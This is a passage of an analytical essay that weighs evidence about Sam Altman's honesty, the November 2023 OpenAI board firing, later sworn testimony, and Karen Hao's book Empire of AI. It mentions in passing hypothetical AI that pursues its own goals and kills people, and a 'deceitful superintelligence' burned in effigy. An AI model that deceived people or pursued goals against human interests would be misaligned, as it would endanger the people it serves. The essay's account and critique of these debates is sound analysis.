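The checking also helped Altman. His rivals had been circulating lurid claims about his private life, and Farrow received nearly a dozen calls about them from officials, investors and competitors. After months of work, the reporters found no evidence for the most persistent of these claims, and the article said so. Farrow said that intermediaries for Elon Musk, some of them paid by Musk, had been pushing such material. Musk declined to be interviewed. Remnick also told listeners that Condé Nast, which owns The New Yorker, has a commercial deal with OpenAI. Any influence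 from that deal would have favoured a gentler article.

The reporters' conclusion is more cautious than their headline. They describe an accumulation of smaller incidents and found no single act that explains why so many colleagues stopped trusting Altman. The article's case therefore depends on the evidence for each incident, which varies greatly in strength.

### What the documents show

Altman's own posts show that his tone about AI changed. In 2015 he wrote on his blog that a superhuman machine could kill everyone without being evil, while pursuing some other goal. In June 2025 he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and promised that "we'll all get better stuff". He still called the alignment problem unsolved, but compared it to the algorithms that keep people scrolling on Instagram. Mowshowitz quotes both posts.

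Marantz argued on the radio that Altman was lying either then or now. But Altman might have changed his mind, and Remnick suggested that new research might have reassured him. Marantz answered that Altman hadn't offered this explanation and had simply redefined the problem. This is a better argument than the accusation of lying, because readers can check it against the two posts.

The history of OpenAI's *superalignment team* is also partly documented in writing. OpenAI set up the team in 2023 to work out how to control systems more intelligent than people, and closed it the following year. It had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the time the team was set up. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the reporters that it had received only 1% to 2%, and a researcher said most of this came from the oldest machines with the worst chips. Jan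 Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, said on the record that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool". OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for products that earn money.

The promise of computing power and the team's closure are therefore certain, and the shortfall is likely. OpenAI had planned to supply the computing power over four years, so a slow start didn't necessarily break the promise, but the team closed before it received the rest.

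The documents conflict about one board vote. When OpenAI created a company whose investors could earn only a limited profit, the board member Holden Karnofsky objected that the deal undervalued the nonprofit. Notes from the time record that he voted against it, but the official minutes record an abstention. Farrow and Marantz report that someone apparently entered the abstention without his consent. OpenAI gave them the minutes and said several employees remember him abstaining. The minutes can't settle the matter because the two sides dispute their accuracy. Karnofsky is also Amodei's brother-in-law, which bears on how independent his support for Amodei's account is.

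### What several named people confirm

Altman, Sutskever and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman all confirmed that they once had a private pact, under which Altman would resign as chief executive if the other two asked him to. Agreement among three participants with different interests is about as strong as evidence of a private conversation gets. Accounts of what the pact meant differ. The article presents it as a condition of Altman getting the title, while Altman says he took the job only because the others asked him to, and Brockman calls the offer "purely altruistic". The board was alarmed when it later found out, with good reason under either interpretation, because two of the chief executive's colleagues had a power over him that it knew nothing about.

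Accounts of the "countries plan", an early idea for raising money from governments, have similar support. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said Brockman wanted to set up a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each party does what is safest for itself and all end up worse off. Each country would fear being the one that had not paid, so all would pay. Page Hedley, a former policy adviser, recalled being aghast at the thought of selling such a technology to Vladimir Putin. Documents from the time support their account. Executives discussed the approach with at least one potential donor, then dropped it after several employees talked about quitting.

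Brockman says he wasn't serious, and OpenAI describes the plan as one of many ideas. On the radio, Farrow gave a harsher version than the printed one. He spoke of a plot to sell AGI to the highest bidder, whereas Clark describes a plan to frighten governments into paying. Both Clark and Hedley have since become critics or competitors of OpenAI, but the documents make it hard to argue that they imagined the plan.

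### What rests on one witness or on unnamed people

Amodei's most serious story is about Microsoft's first investment. OpenAI's charter contained a "merge-and-assist" clause, under which the company would stop competing with a safety-minded project that was close to AGI and help it instead. Amodei put this clause first on a list of safety demands, and Altman agreed to protect it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. He says Altman denied the provision existed, even after Amodei read it aloud, and that he had to get another colleague to confirm it. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

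The contract can show whether the provision existed, but the evidence that Altman denied it comes mostly from Amodei, unless the colleague has also spoken. The story matters because it bears directly on why Amodei left OpenAI, and because the denial would be a clear falsehood about a safety commitment rather than a vague promise.

Amodei's notes also describe a meeting where Altman accused him and his sister Daniela of plotting a coup, and said a senior executive had told him so. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied it. Altman then denied having made the claim, according to a person briefed on the exchange. Altman remembers accusing them only of "political behavior". His account makes it very likely that the meeting took place, but it is still unclear whether he denied making the claim.

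Notes written at the time are better evidence than memories because later events can't have altered them. They are still one person's version, and Amodei now runs OpenAI's closest rival. He also wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself," so he had already begun to form a view of Altman when he was recording events.

Anonymous sources supply much of the rest. Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a Manhattan Project for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When asked for evidence, he said, "I've heard things," and never sent any. Altman says he doesn't recall putting it quite that way. An official's memory of a meeting is useful evidence, but readers can't judge this official's reliability or motives without knowing who the official is.

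The most quoted lines about Altman are the weakest evidence. An unnamed board member called him "unconstrained by truth" and said he had an almost "sociopathic" lack of concern about the effects of deceiving people. This shows how angry one board member was, but it contains nothing that readers could check or that Altman could answer. Farrow himself considers some of the critics' terms extreme.

In a more minor story, colleagues recalled that Altman claimed to have been a champion table tennis player, then turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman says the claim was probably a joke. His colleagues may have remembered his words correctly but not realized he was joking.

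### The case for Altman

Altman answered the article in a blog post that April, soon after somebody threw a petrol bomb at his house. He called the article "incendiary" and wrote that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives", as TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reported. He also said he wasn't proud of being conflict-averse or of how he had handled the dispute with the board, and he apologised to people he had hurt, but he didn't rebut particular episodes. The post supports the explanation his defenders at Y Combinator had given Hagey, that he tells people what they want to hear because he dislikes confrontation.

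The timing of the attack doesn't show that the article caused it. *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) reports that the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who examined online posts by the accused man, blamed talk of existential risk instead.

Altman's friends describe someone who inspires loyalty. Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, helped him return to OpenAI in 2023 and later said Altman had been "focused not on himself, but OpenAI" (Fortune, 2025). Kornfield called him a servant leader. Both men know Altman and their judgements are sincere, but neither had to rely on his word inside OpenAI, so their accounts don't contradict those of the colleagues who did.

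Reece (2026), in *Sam Altman profile misses the mark*, objected that Farrow and Marantz's article rehashed a two-year-old argument about "personality quirks and office drama" when the reporters could have investigated what AI will do to the economy and society. The complaint about novelty is partly fair, because Hagey and Karen Hao had drawn much the same picture a year earlier. Farrow and Marantz mostly added documents, dates and replies, but a disputed account of someone's honesty needs those. Mowshowitz, who is very critical of Altman, found the article mostly fair but thought its descriptions often made ordinary behaviour look suspicious. He also found Altman's account of the break with Musk more accurate than Musk's.

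These works agree closely, but they probably rely on interviews with many of the same people. Several of the most important witnesses are also linked to one another. Clark and both Amodeis co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky belongs to the Amodei family. Wright suggested another reason for the sudden criticism in 2026, which he called speculation. OpenAI had lost ground to Anthropic, so employees and investors who feared for the value of their shares were more willing to complain about Altman. That would explain the timing of the criticism, but not why managers at Loopt had complained about him many years earlier.

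Farrow said he did not come away thinking Altman was a villain. He thinks Altman often believes what he is saying at the time, and that this makes him so persuasive. Someone who believes each of two incompatible promises when he makes them isn't lying in the usual sense, but that doesn't help the people who relied on them.

The people Farrow and Marantz interviewed disagreed about what standard Altman should be held to. Some regarded his conduct as normal for a successful executive, or at worst as bad management. Others thought that anyone building a technology as dangerous as AI should meet a higher standard. Altman had once made that argument himself, when he recruited researchers by telling them that AI could destroy humanity and that OpenAI would be the responsible place to build it. Some took large pay cuts to join, including Sutskever, who turned down $6 million a year at Google.

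## What happened in the November 2023 firing, and which accounts held up?

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive. The four were Sutskever, Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer website Quora. Altman was in Las Vegas for a motor race and heard the news from Sutskever on a video call. The board made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned from the company that day. On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. On Monday Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new research group, and 745 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. By Wednesday Altman was back, and of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

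Hagey and Hao both published their books in May 2025. Sutskever testified that October, and a jury heard from him, Murati, Toner and Altman in May 2026. Readers therefore have a rare chance to compare the books' accounts of the firing, which drew on private interviews, with what the same people later said in public under questioning from hostile lawyers.

### What the press reported first

The board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" and gave no examples. The directors then said very little for days, so reporters relied on employees, investors and Altman's friends. By early December, reporters had produced four main explanations.

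The claim that effective altruists had plotted the firing began as an inference from who was on the board. Toner and McCauley had ties to the movement, and Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, one of its main funders. In *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion piece for The Information, Vinod Khosla blamed misplaced concern about existential risk. His firm had invested in OpenAI.

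The story of a secret breakthrough came from Reuters, which reported on 22 November, citing two unnamed people, that researchers had warned the board in a letter about a powerful discovery. It linked this to a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. Reuters had not seen the letter, and The Verge soon quoted another unnamed person who said the board had never received one.

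Other reporters described a power struggle. The day after the firing, Fortune (2023) identified Sutskever as a key figure. Bloomberg News reported that Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October and that Sutskever had then appealed to other directors.

The last explanation was the board's own, that Altman had not been candid with it. Axios obtained an internal memo telling staff that the firing was not a response to "malfeasance". Axios also reported growing distrust of Altman. In December The Washington Post reported that complaints about abusive behaviour had been a major factor.

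No director explained the decision in detail until May 2024, when Toner gave a podcast interview. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported her most quoted claim, that the board had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Toner also said that Altman had concealed his ownership of OpenAI's startup investment fund and had given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures. She said two executives had described psychological abuse and shown the board screenshots.

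Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the firing, rejected Toner and McCauley's account in The Economist. Toner had complained that nobody told the board about the release of ChatGPT. Taylor and Summers pointed out that OpenAI had released it as a research project, using a model that had been available for months, which helps explain the silence but doesn't contradict her.

### What the longer accounts added

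Hagey published the core of her account in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz summarised it point by point in *OpenAI #12*, and Transformer compared her book with Hao's. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises the excerpt from Hao's book in The Atlantic. Farrow and Marantz's article appeared in April 2026, after Sutskever's deposition had become public but before the trial.

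| | Hagey | Hao | Farrow and Marantz | Sworn testimony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who went to the board** | Sutskever and Murati | Sutskever and Murati | Sutskever, with help from colleagues | Sutskever confided in Toner, and Murati supplied most of his evidence |
| **Evidence** | Dozens of examples, many with Murati's screenshots | Complaints from several senior executives | About 70 pages of messages and documents | A 52-page memo on Altman and a separate one on Brockman |
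| **Reason for the firing** | Lying and "toxic" management | Habitual lying and manipulation | A pattern of deception | A pattern of behaviour, with no single cause |
| **Part played by safety** | Altman misreported or bypassed safety reviews | The same, and Sutskever did not want him in charge of AGI | Altman misled people about safety in particular | Sutskever thought his conduct would hinder safe AGI |
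| **Why the board lost** | It kept quiet to protect Murati, who then turned against it | It explained too little, staff feared for their shares, and Sutskever gave way | Altman organised a campaign to return | The board was inexperienced and rushed, and Sutskever feared OpenAI would collapse |

Kevin Roose's book came out after the trial, so any agreement with the testimony doesn't test his sources. But in the week of the firing, as a New York Times columnist, he described it as a contest between people who saw AI as a profitable new tool and people who saw it as dangerous and in need of restraint. His book's focus on feuds is closer to what the witnesses described. Sutskever and Murati, who had spent years building the products, complained about how Altman treated people.

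Hagey reports the most specific allegations. Several involve the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that was supposed to review products before release. Altman reportedly told directors that this body had approved three additions to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the body's approval, and nobody informed the directors. Altman also reportedly told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need a review. The company's top lawyer denied saying so.

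In October 2023 Toner published an article that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Altman then reportedly told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board, but McCauley had said no such thing. Hagey considers this the most serious allegation. It is also stronger than most of the others because the directors could check it by asking McCauley. Altman rejects the general accusation of dishonesty. He told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

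Readers still took different explanations from Hagey's excerpt. Al-Sibai wrote in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that power struggles were among the main causes. Mowshowitz attributed the firing to ordinary misconduct by a chief executive. The two explanations are compatible, since much of the alleged lying was about who would control the research or sit on the board.

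### Sutskever under oath

When Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever on 1 October 2025, he confirmed the main story in the books. After he discussed Altman with the three independent directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He then wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He wanted the board to fire Altman, and he sent the memo to those three directors as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

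The New Yorker's figure of about 70 pages is larger than Sutskever's 52. Farrow and Marantz may have counted the Brockman memo, which Sutskever's lawyers had and Musk's lawyers had not yet seen. Sutskever wrote the text of the memos, but he testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati.

Sarah Eddy, a lawyer representing OpenAI, asked Ilya Sutskever what he had done to check the claims. He had checked very little. He wrote in his memo that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He also hadn't asked OpenAI's in-house lawyer about the GPT-4 Turbo story, and he didn't know whether the model had gone through a safety review or whether Altman had opposed one. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

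The books have the same problem. Hagey reports that after Murati criticised Altman, he brought the head of human resources to their private meetings until Murati promised not to share her criticism with the board. Sutskever's memo contains a similar complaint under a heading about "subtle retaliation", but Sutskever never spoke to the human resources executive who attended. Both accounts may therefore come from Murati alone. That doesn't make her unreliable, but a screenshot of a written exchange doesn't necessarily show that Altman had lied about a conversation elsewhere.

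Eddy also read Sutskever two sentences from Hagey's article. In one, Hagey wrote that Sutskever had been waiting until the make-up of the board would allow Altman to be replaced. Sutskever said this was correct. Reid Hoffman and two other directors had left in 2023, reducing the board from nine members to six, so four votes were now enough. In the other, Hagey wrote that Sutskever had expected employees to cheer. Sutskever said he had expected them not to feel strongly either way.

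Sutskever had not spoken to Hagey for the article, so someone else must have told her what he was thinking. Her sources knew his plan, probably because he had discussed it with them, but they were wrong about what he privately expected, or exaggerated it. Similar caution is warranted when any of these books reports the thoughts of someone who didn't talk to the author.

The deposition also has limits. Sutskever still owned part of OpenAI, thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, and had founded a competing lab. His stake gave him a reason to protect OpenAI's reputation, which makes his criticism of Altman more credible. He also admitted that he had once supported removing Toner from the board and had discussed it with Altman. He considered her article close to "obviously inappropriate".

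### What the trial added

Jurors watched Murati's recorded testimony on 6 May 2026. She said her concern was that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also said he was sometimes deceptive with her. She was now making, under her own name, a complaint that had reached most readers through Hagey and Hao.

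Murati's role in the firing itself is less certain. When The New York Times reported in March 2024 that she had played a pivotal part, her lawyer denied that she had approached the board to get Altman fired. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that Sutskever told the court he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". The denial and the testimony could both be accurate if she discussed removing Altman with Sutskever and gave the directors evidence without asking them to fire him.

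Press reports of the trial contain mistakes and exaggerations too. The Star claimed in a headline that Sutskever had collected proof for a year. In his deposition, he said only that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and that "planning" was the wrong word because he hadn't thought it feasible. His testimony still weakens the theory that he acted because Altman reduced his role in October 2023, since his doubts began long before then.

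Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Murati said Musk was "creating chaos" among executives, but Khaleej Times says she was talking about Altman. Khaleej Times is almost certainly right, because Musk left OpenAI's board in early 2018 and Murati joined the company later that year.

### Was it an effective altruist plot?

Hagey's excerpt opens with a dinner at which Peter Thiel warned Altman that effective altruists had taken over OpenAI and convinced half the company. Mowshowitz, who shares many of the safety movement's worries, accepts that the conversation probably took place. But he objects that readers may mistake Thiel's theory for Hagey's conclusion, even though the rest of her article contradicts it. His objection is reasonable, because the dinner is evidence only of what Thiel believed and what Altman had heard.

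OpenAI's lawyers were still pursuing this connection in 2025. Eddy had Sutskever confirm, as far as he knew, that Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, that Open Philanthropy was associated with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. These links are real, but they don't show that Toner, Karnofsky or Amodei planned the firing.

The best evidence for a plot is Sutskever's testimony that, the day after the firing, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would take charge. He didn't know which side had suggested it. On a call with the board, Dario and Daniela Amodei expressed "excitement" and raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. Sutskever was unhappy about the idea and recalled Toner as its strongest supporter.

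The press had reported in 2023 that Amodei turned the board down. The excitement was not publicly known then, and Drew focused a report for The Information on it when the deposition became public.

This behavior could have come from a director who wanted Anthropic to take over OpenAI, or from a board that had fired its chief executive without a permanent replacement. The directors reportedly offered the job to Nat Friedman, who used to run the software site GitHub, and to Alex Wang of Scale AI, neither of whom was part of the effective altruism movement. Two of the four directors who voted for the firing also had no known ties to the movement. One of them, Sutskever, had started the process and opposed the merger. Nobody has produced a message or a witness showing that effective altruists planned the firing.

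Mowshowitz goes too far when he says the firing had nothing to do with existential risk. According to Hao, Sutskever told three directors that he didn't think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz's finding that some board members thought Altman's job gave him responsibility for humanity's future and did not trust him with it. The directors took dishonesty more seriously because they thought AI could be so dangerous, and some of the alleged falsehoods were about safety reviews. But they were not reacting to a dangerous new system, and Shear said at the time that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

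Fortune (2025) notes that early coverage emphasised AI safety, while later reporting emphasised complaints by Murati, Sutskever and other executives. The evidence supports that change of emphasis, though Sutskever's complaint was partly about safety.

### Why the board lost

Some commentators saw how the board would lose before they knew why it had fired Altman. On 19 November, two days after the firing, Fortune (2023) quoted its own journalist Jeremy Kahn calling OpenAI's structure "basically a time bomb". A nonprofit board formally controlled the company, but Microsoft supplied most of the money and computing power. In the same article, Gary Marcus predicted that investors and employees would soon defeat the directors.

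Employees also had a lot of money at stake, because the firing put at risk a planned sale of their shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Microsoft's offer of jobs to Altman's team made the employees' threat to leave credible. Farrow and Marantz add that Altman gathered advisers at his house, including the communications consultant Chris Lehane and Brian Chesky of Airbnb. Chesky sent a journalist negative information about the board. Altman reportedly told Murati that his team was looking for damaging material on her and the others responsible; he says he doesn't remember this.

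The directors made their position worse by refusing to explain themselves. Hagey writes that they were protecting Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, but that they didn't explain the decision even to her when they made her interim chief executive. According to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a retelling of Hao's book in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, Murati later became the first person to sign the letter demanding Altman's return. During the crisis Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." The exchange became a trial exhibit and then an internet joke.

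Sutskever recalled that executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. He said Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever disagreed and signed the employees' letter to save the company. He denied having worried about his own shares. The board's power depended on its willingness to let OpenAI fall apart, and Sutskever, who had started the process, was unwilling to let that happen.

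### What the verdict decided

The firing was a side issue in Musk's lawsuit, but his lawyers used it to attack Altman's honesty. The jury found only that Musk had sued too late. Gerrit De Vynck of The Washington Post explained on PBS that the judge needed a trial to settle the question of timing because the two sides disagreed about what Musk had known and when.

Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* (2026) reported that the finding on the time limit covered both main claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Judge Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported that finding, according to Fortune (2026). Neither she nor the jury ruled on whether Altman had lied to the board, whether the directors were right to fire him, or whether Sutskever's memo was accurate. The verdict therefore doesn't clear Altman of the board's accusation.

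### What is still in dispute

Witness testimony has settled most of the dispute over why the directors fired Altman. Toner testified that they acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, which is essentially what Hagey and Hao had reported a year earlier. Their anonymous sources were right about the main complaint and who had made it. Nothing in the testimony supports the story that a discovery from Q* caused the firing.

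People still disagree about whether Altman's conduct justified the firing. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and concluded in March 2024 that his behaviour "did not mandate removal". That finding doesn't settle the disagreement, because the directors may have had good reasons to fire him even if nothing obliged them to. OpenAI's summary attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust and said that concerns about product safety had not caused it. Toner and McCauley, whom the firm interviewed, continued to defend their decision. According to Farrow and Marantz, WilmerHale never released a written report, so outsiders can't see which of the allegations it examined or what it made of Murati's screenshots.

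## What does Empire of AI argue, and how well does the argument hold?

Karen Hao reported Altman's firing in detail, but she doubts that a more honest chief executive would have solved the problem. She told Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*, that people who ask whether Altman is good or bad overlook that a few executives, whoever they are, can make decisions for billions of people who cannot hold them to account. *Empire of AI* is her explanation of how they got that power.

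Hao had her thesis before she decided to tell the story through OpenAI. According to C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao’s new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence*, she started thinking about a book in mid-2022, after writing a series called "AI Colonialism" for MIT Technology Review. The book therefore moves between offices in San Francisco and workers or activists in Africa and Latin America, and each half leaves less room for the other. Deck (2025), in *The True Threat of OpenAI*, admired the argument but noted that it often fades into the background while Hao returns to office intrigue.

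### What Hao means by empire

Historical empires "seized and extracted resources that were not their own", Hao writes in a passage reprinted on the Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao* page. They made conquered people work those resources and claimed to be superior in order to justify it. The sociologist Tibor Dessewffy, in *Too early to tell*, finds four parallels with AI companies in the book:

| What empires did | Hao's parallel |
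|---|---|
| Took resources | Companies collect writing, pictures and personal data from the internet, and build data centres that compete with residents for land, water and power |
| Exploited labour | Contractors in poorer countries prepare data for very little pay, and the finished systems threaten other people's jobs |
| Controlled knowledge | Companies employ most of the leading researchers and decide what the public learns about AI |
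| Claimed a civilising mission | Companies say that AGI will benefit all of humanity |

Rivalry is also part of the comparison. Hao used to describe the whole industry as one empire, but in the book each company is an empire of its own. She told Hendrix that the British claimed to be better than the Dutch, and the French better than the British, so each said it had to expand before a worse empire did. OpenAI likewise presented itself as the good alternative to Google.

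Belief in AGI connects these parallels. If AGI will bring either extraordinary abundance or disaster, and somebody is going to build it, then the most responsible people should build it first. To be first they need the biggest models, and it becomes acceptable to use the data, labour and electricity those models require. Dessewffy calls this an "end-goal logic", in which people judge a decision by an imagined future instead of by its effects now.

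Hao thinks it helps Altman that nobody agrees on what AGI is. In an interview with Drilled, a climate news site, she said he presents AGI to Congress as a cure for cancer and climate change, to chief executives as a substitute for hiring workers, and to consumers as a friend or assistant.

The demand for bigger models comes from *scaling laws*, formulas that predict how much scaling improves a language model. The improvement is much slower than the proportional one Deck describes. In a 2020 paper by OpenAI researchers, a model's prediction error fell roughly in line with *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁵, where *C* is the computing power used to train it. Ten times as much computing power therefore cut the error by about 11%, and cutting it by another 11% would require ten times as much again. A company that relies on this method will keep wanting more hardware. Altman has said he wants 250 gigawatts of data centres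 by 2033, about 45 times New York City's average power use, based on the figure Hao gave Scientific American.

The scaling laws support Hao's description of an appetite with no natural limit, but they contradict her statement to Drilled that there is "no scientific basis" for choosing to scale. OpenAI's researchers had measured the trend, and larger models turned out to be better. Their measurements couldn't show whether the improvement justified the harm to everyone else, which is Hao's underlying question.

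### The 2020 profile

Hao gathered her first major evidence about OpenAI in 2019, when she spent three days at its office for MIT Technology Review and conducted nearly three dozen interviews with staff, former staff and others in the field. Her profile came out in February 2020, and The Next Web reported on it that month in *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020). A forum post titled *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review feature on OpenAI?* quotes the main finding, "a misalignment between what the company publicly espouses and how it operates". Hao wrote that competitiveness and the need for money were eroding OpenAI's commitment to openness and collaboration. Many of her sources were anonymous because they had no permission to speak or feared retaliation.

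Hao told Cadwalladr that she began her first interview, with Brockman and Sutskever, by asking why anyone should spend billions of dollars on AGI. Brockman was silent for about 12 seconds, which she took as a bad sign, but people also pause to think. She had better evidence in her other observation, that OpenAI tightly controlled what she could see and whom she could meet although it described itself as transparent.

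The profile has held up well. OpenAI went on to publish less and sell more, as Hao suggested it would. She reached her judgement almost three years before ChatGPT came out and before the later scandals, so hindsight can't have shaped it. The profile also led OpenAI to stop dealing with her for three years.

Musk responded to the profile by calling for more transparency and regulation. According to Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism*, he also tweeted that his confidence in Dario Amodei "for safety is not high". Amodei left within a year to start a company that promised to take safety more seriously.

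### The workers in Kenya and Venezuela

Before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI needed a filter to stop its models from producing violent or abusive text. Building the filter required thousands of examples that people had read and sorted. OpenAI hired Sama, an outsourcing firm with workers in Nairobi, to sort extreme examples from the internet and scenes that OpenAI's own models had generated.

One of those workers, Mophat Okinyi, was on the sexual content team and had to review 15,000 passages a month, some of them describing the rape of children. He had to decide, for instance, whether sexual content was abusive and whether it involved a child. Sama paid him less than $13 a day. Assuming 22 working days a month, he had to review about 680 passages a day, for less than two cents each. Okinyi became depressed, and his wife left with his stepdaughter.

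This is some of the strongest evidence in the book. Okinyi spoke under his own name about work he had done himself, and Billy Perrigo had reported in Time in January 2023 that Sama's workers on the OpenAI contract took home less than $2 an hour. Hao told Hendrix that when she first wrote about the workers for The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI responded that such work was necessary for its mission of benefiting humanity, which is a good example of the reasoning she criticises.

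Other workers rate chatbots' answers so that the models learn which ones people prefer. Winnie, a Kenyan woman who did this for Scale AI's platform Remotasks, told Hao that she waited months for a task and, when one came, worked 22 hours straight to feed her children. She struggled with the unpredictability of the work rather than with disturbing content.

Dessewffy objects that AI companies didn't create this poverty. In Venezuela, where the economy had collapsed, data work helped people survive, and he thinks it gave them a little control over their lives. This is true, but Hao's reporting shows that the companies also looked for places in crisis. According to a passage quoted in *Empire of AI, an appreciation*, Venezuela suited them because it had good internet connections and educated people who would now work for almost any wage.

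In *AI will kill us/save us*, Bishop supports Hao on this from experience. Bishop worked for 17 years at Appen, one of the data companies in the book, though in a different division, and confirms that managing workers by algorithm and moving from country to country in search of cheap labour became standard business practice. This corroboration is valuable because few reviewers have seen the industry from inside.

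### The data centres in Chile and Uruguay

Google planned a data centre in Cerrillos, on the edge of Santiago, and wanted to cool it with drinking water during a long drought. Most of Chile's water is privately controlled, but Cerrillos has a public supply. Residents knocked on doors, handed out leaflets and got the attention of Google's headquarters in California. Hao says Google then sent representatives who spoke only English. The protests delayed the project for five years, and the government set up a forum where residents can discuss data centres with officials and companies.

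Hao heard much of this from the activists, and she later corrected the book's figure for how much water the centre would use. The error makes the threat look much larger than it was, but it doesn't affect the book's account of the plan, the protest and the delay. Deck describes a better-documented case in Uruguay, where Daniel Pena, a scholar in Montevideo, sued the environment ministry to obtain the water terms of another proposed Google data centre and won in 2023.

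The Chilean case is weaker evidence about AGI. Google proposed the Cerrillos centre in 2019, before ChatGPT started the rush to build, and its data centres also run search, video and email. The residents were resisting an ordinary cloud computing project, so their story shows how a rich company treats a poorer town, but not that belief in AGI was the reason. They also stopped the project for years, which suggests that Google had much less power over them than a colonial government would have had.

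### Boomers and Doomers

Hao divides many people at OpenAI into "Boomers", who expected AI to bring abundance and wanted to build it quickly, and "Doomers", who feared that it could kill everyone. She thinks each group made the company more powerful. The Boomers wanted bigger models and more products. The Doomers publicized how powerful the technology would be, argued that careful people had to build it first, and gave OpenAI a moral reason to stop publishing its methods. Bianet's *Behind the scenes of the Empire of AI* describes the resulting choice between utopia and apocalypse as a way of hiding the industry's harms.

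She doesn't accuse either group of simply lying. Some employees told her early on that they had joined for the salary and the research, and didn't really believe in AGI. By the time she wrote the book, some of them fully believed in it. She concluded that people gradually come to believe what their work requires them to say. She is unsure about Altman, and told Scientific American that he might be a believer or might just find the beliefs useful. At company retreats described in the book, Sutskever twice burned a wooden figure representing a deceitful superintelligence. The scene is memorable, but it is little evidence of whether the fear behind it was reasonable.

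The founding of Anthropic supports Hao's argument best. According to Prometheus Root's summary of *Empire of AI*, she traces the split to a dispute over selling access to GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Farrow and Marantz put more weight on Amodei's loss of trust in Altman during the first Microsoft deal. Both could have contributed, since the deal came a year earlier and made OpenAI more dependent on selling products.

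Whatever their reasons for leaving OpenAI, the people who left kept trying to scale up AI. Amodei and several colleagues who later founded Anthropic with him had co-written the 2020 paper on scaling laws. Hao told Hendrix that Anthropic joined the same race as everyone else. A group that worried about powerful AI helped discover how to build it, objected to how OpenAI was using it, and started another company to build more of it. Someone who wanted to slow the race could reasonably see this as a failure, even if everyone involved was sincere.

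But the two labels don't fit everyone. In Dessewffy's reading, Hao portrays Altman as both ambitious and anxious about the collapse of civilisation, which makes him a Boomer and a Doomer at once. Big Think describes another division at OpenAI, between those who thought AGI required private investment and those who thought investors would corrupt the mission. People could take either side of that dispute whatever they thought about the risk of extinction.

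Not everyone who fears AI wants to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban, which would end the expansion Hao describes. Their institute helped DeepMind early on, but it makes little sense to say they serve an expansion they are trying to outlaw.

### How well does the comparison with empire work?

In *Digital Bandung*, published in The Ideas Letter, the historian Quinn Slobodian calls Hao's book tremendously insightful but argues that "empire", now a fashionable word for technology companies, "adds little analytically". Real empires governed cheaply through local middlemen who profited from the arrangement, and were less centralised and overwhelming than critics tend to imagine. People under colonial rule also knew it, whereas most people hardly notice a company collecting their data. Many enjoy what they get in return, and more than half of Americans own technology shares directly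 or through pensions and funds.

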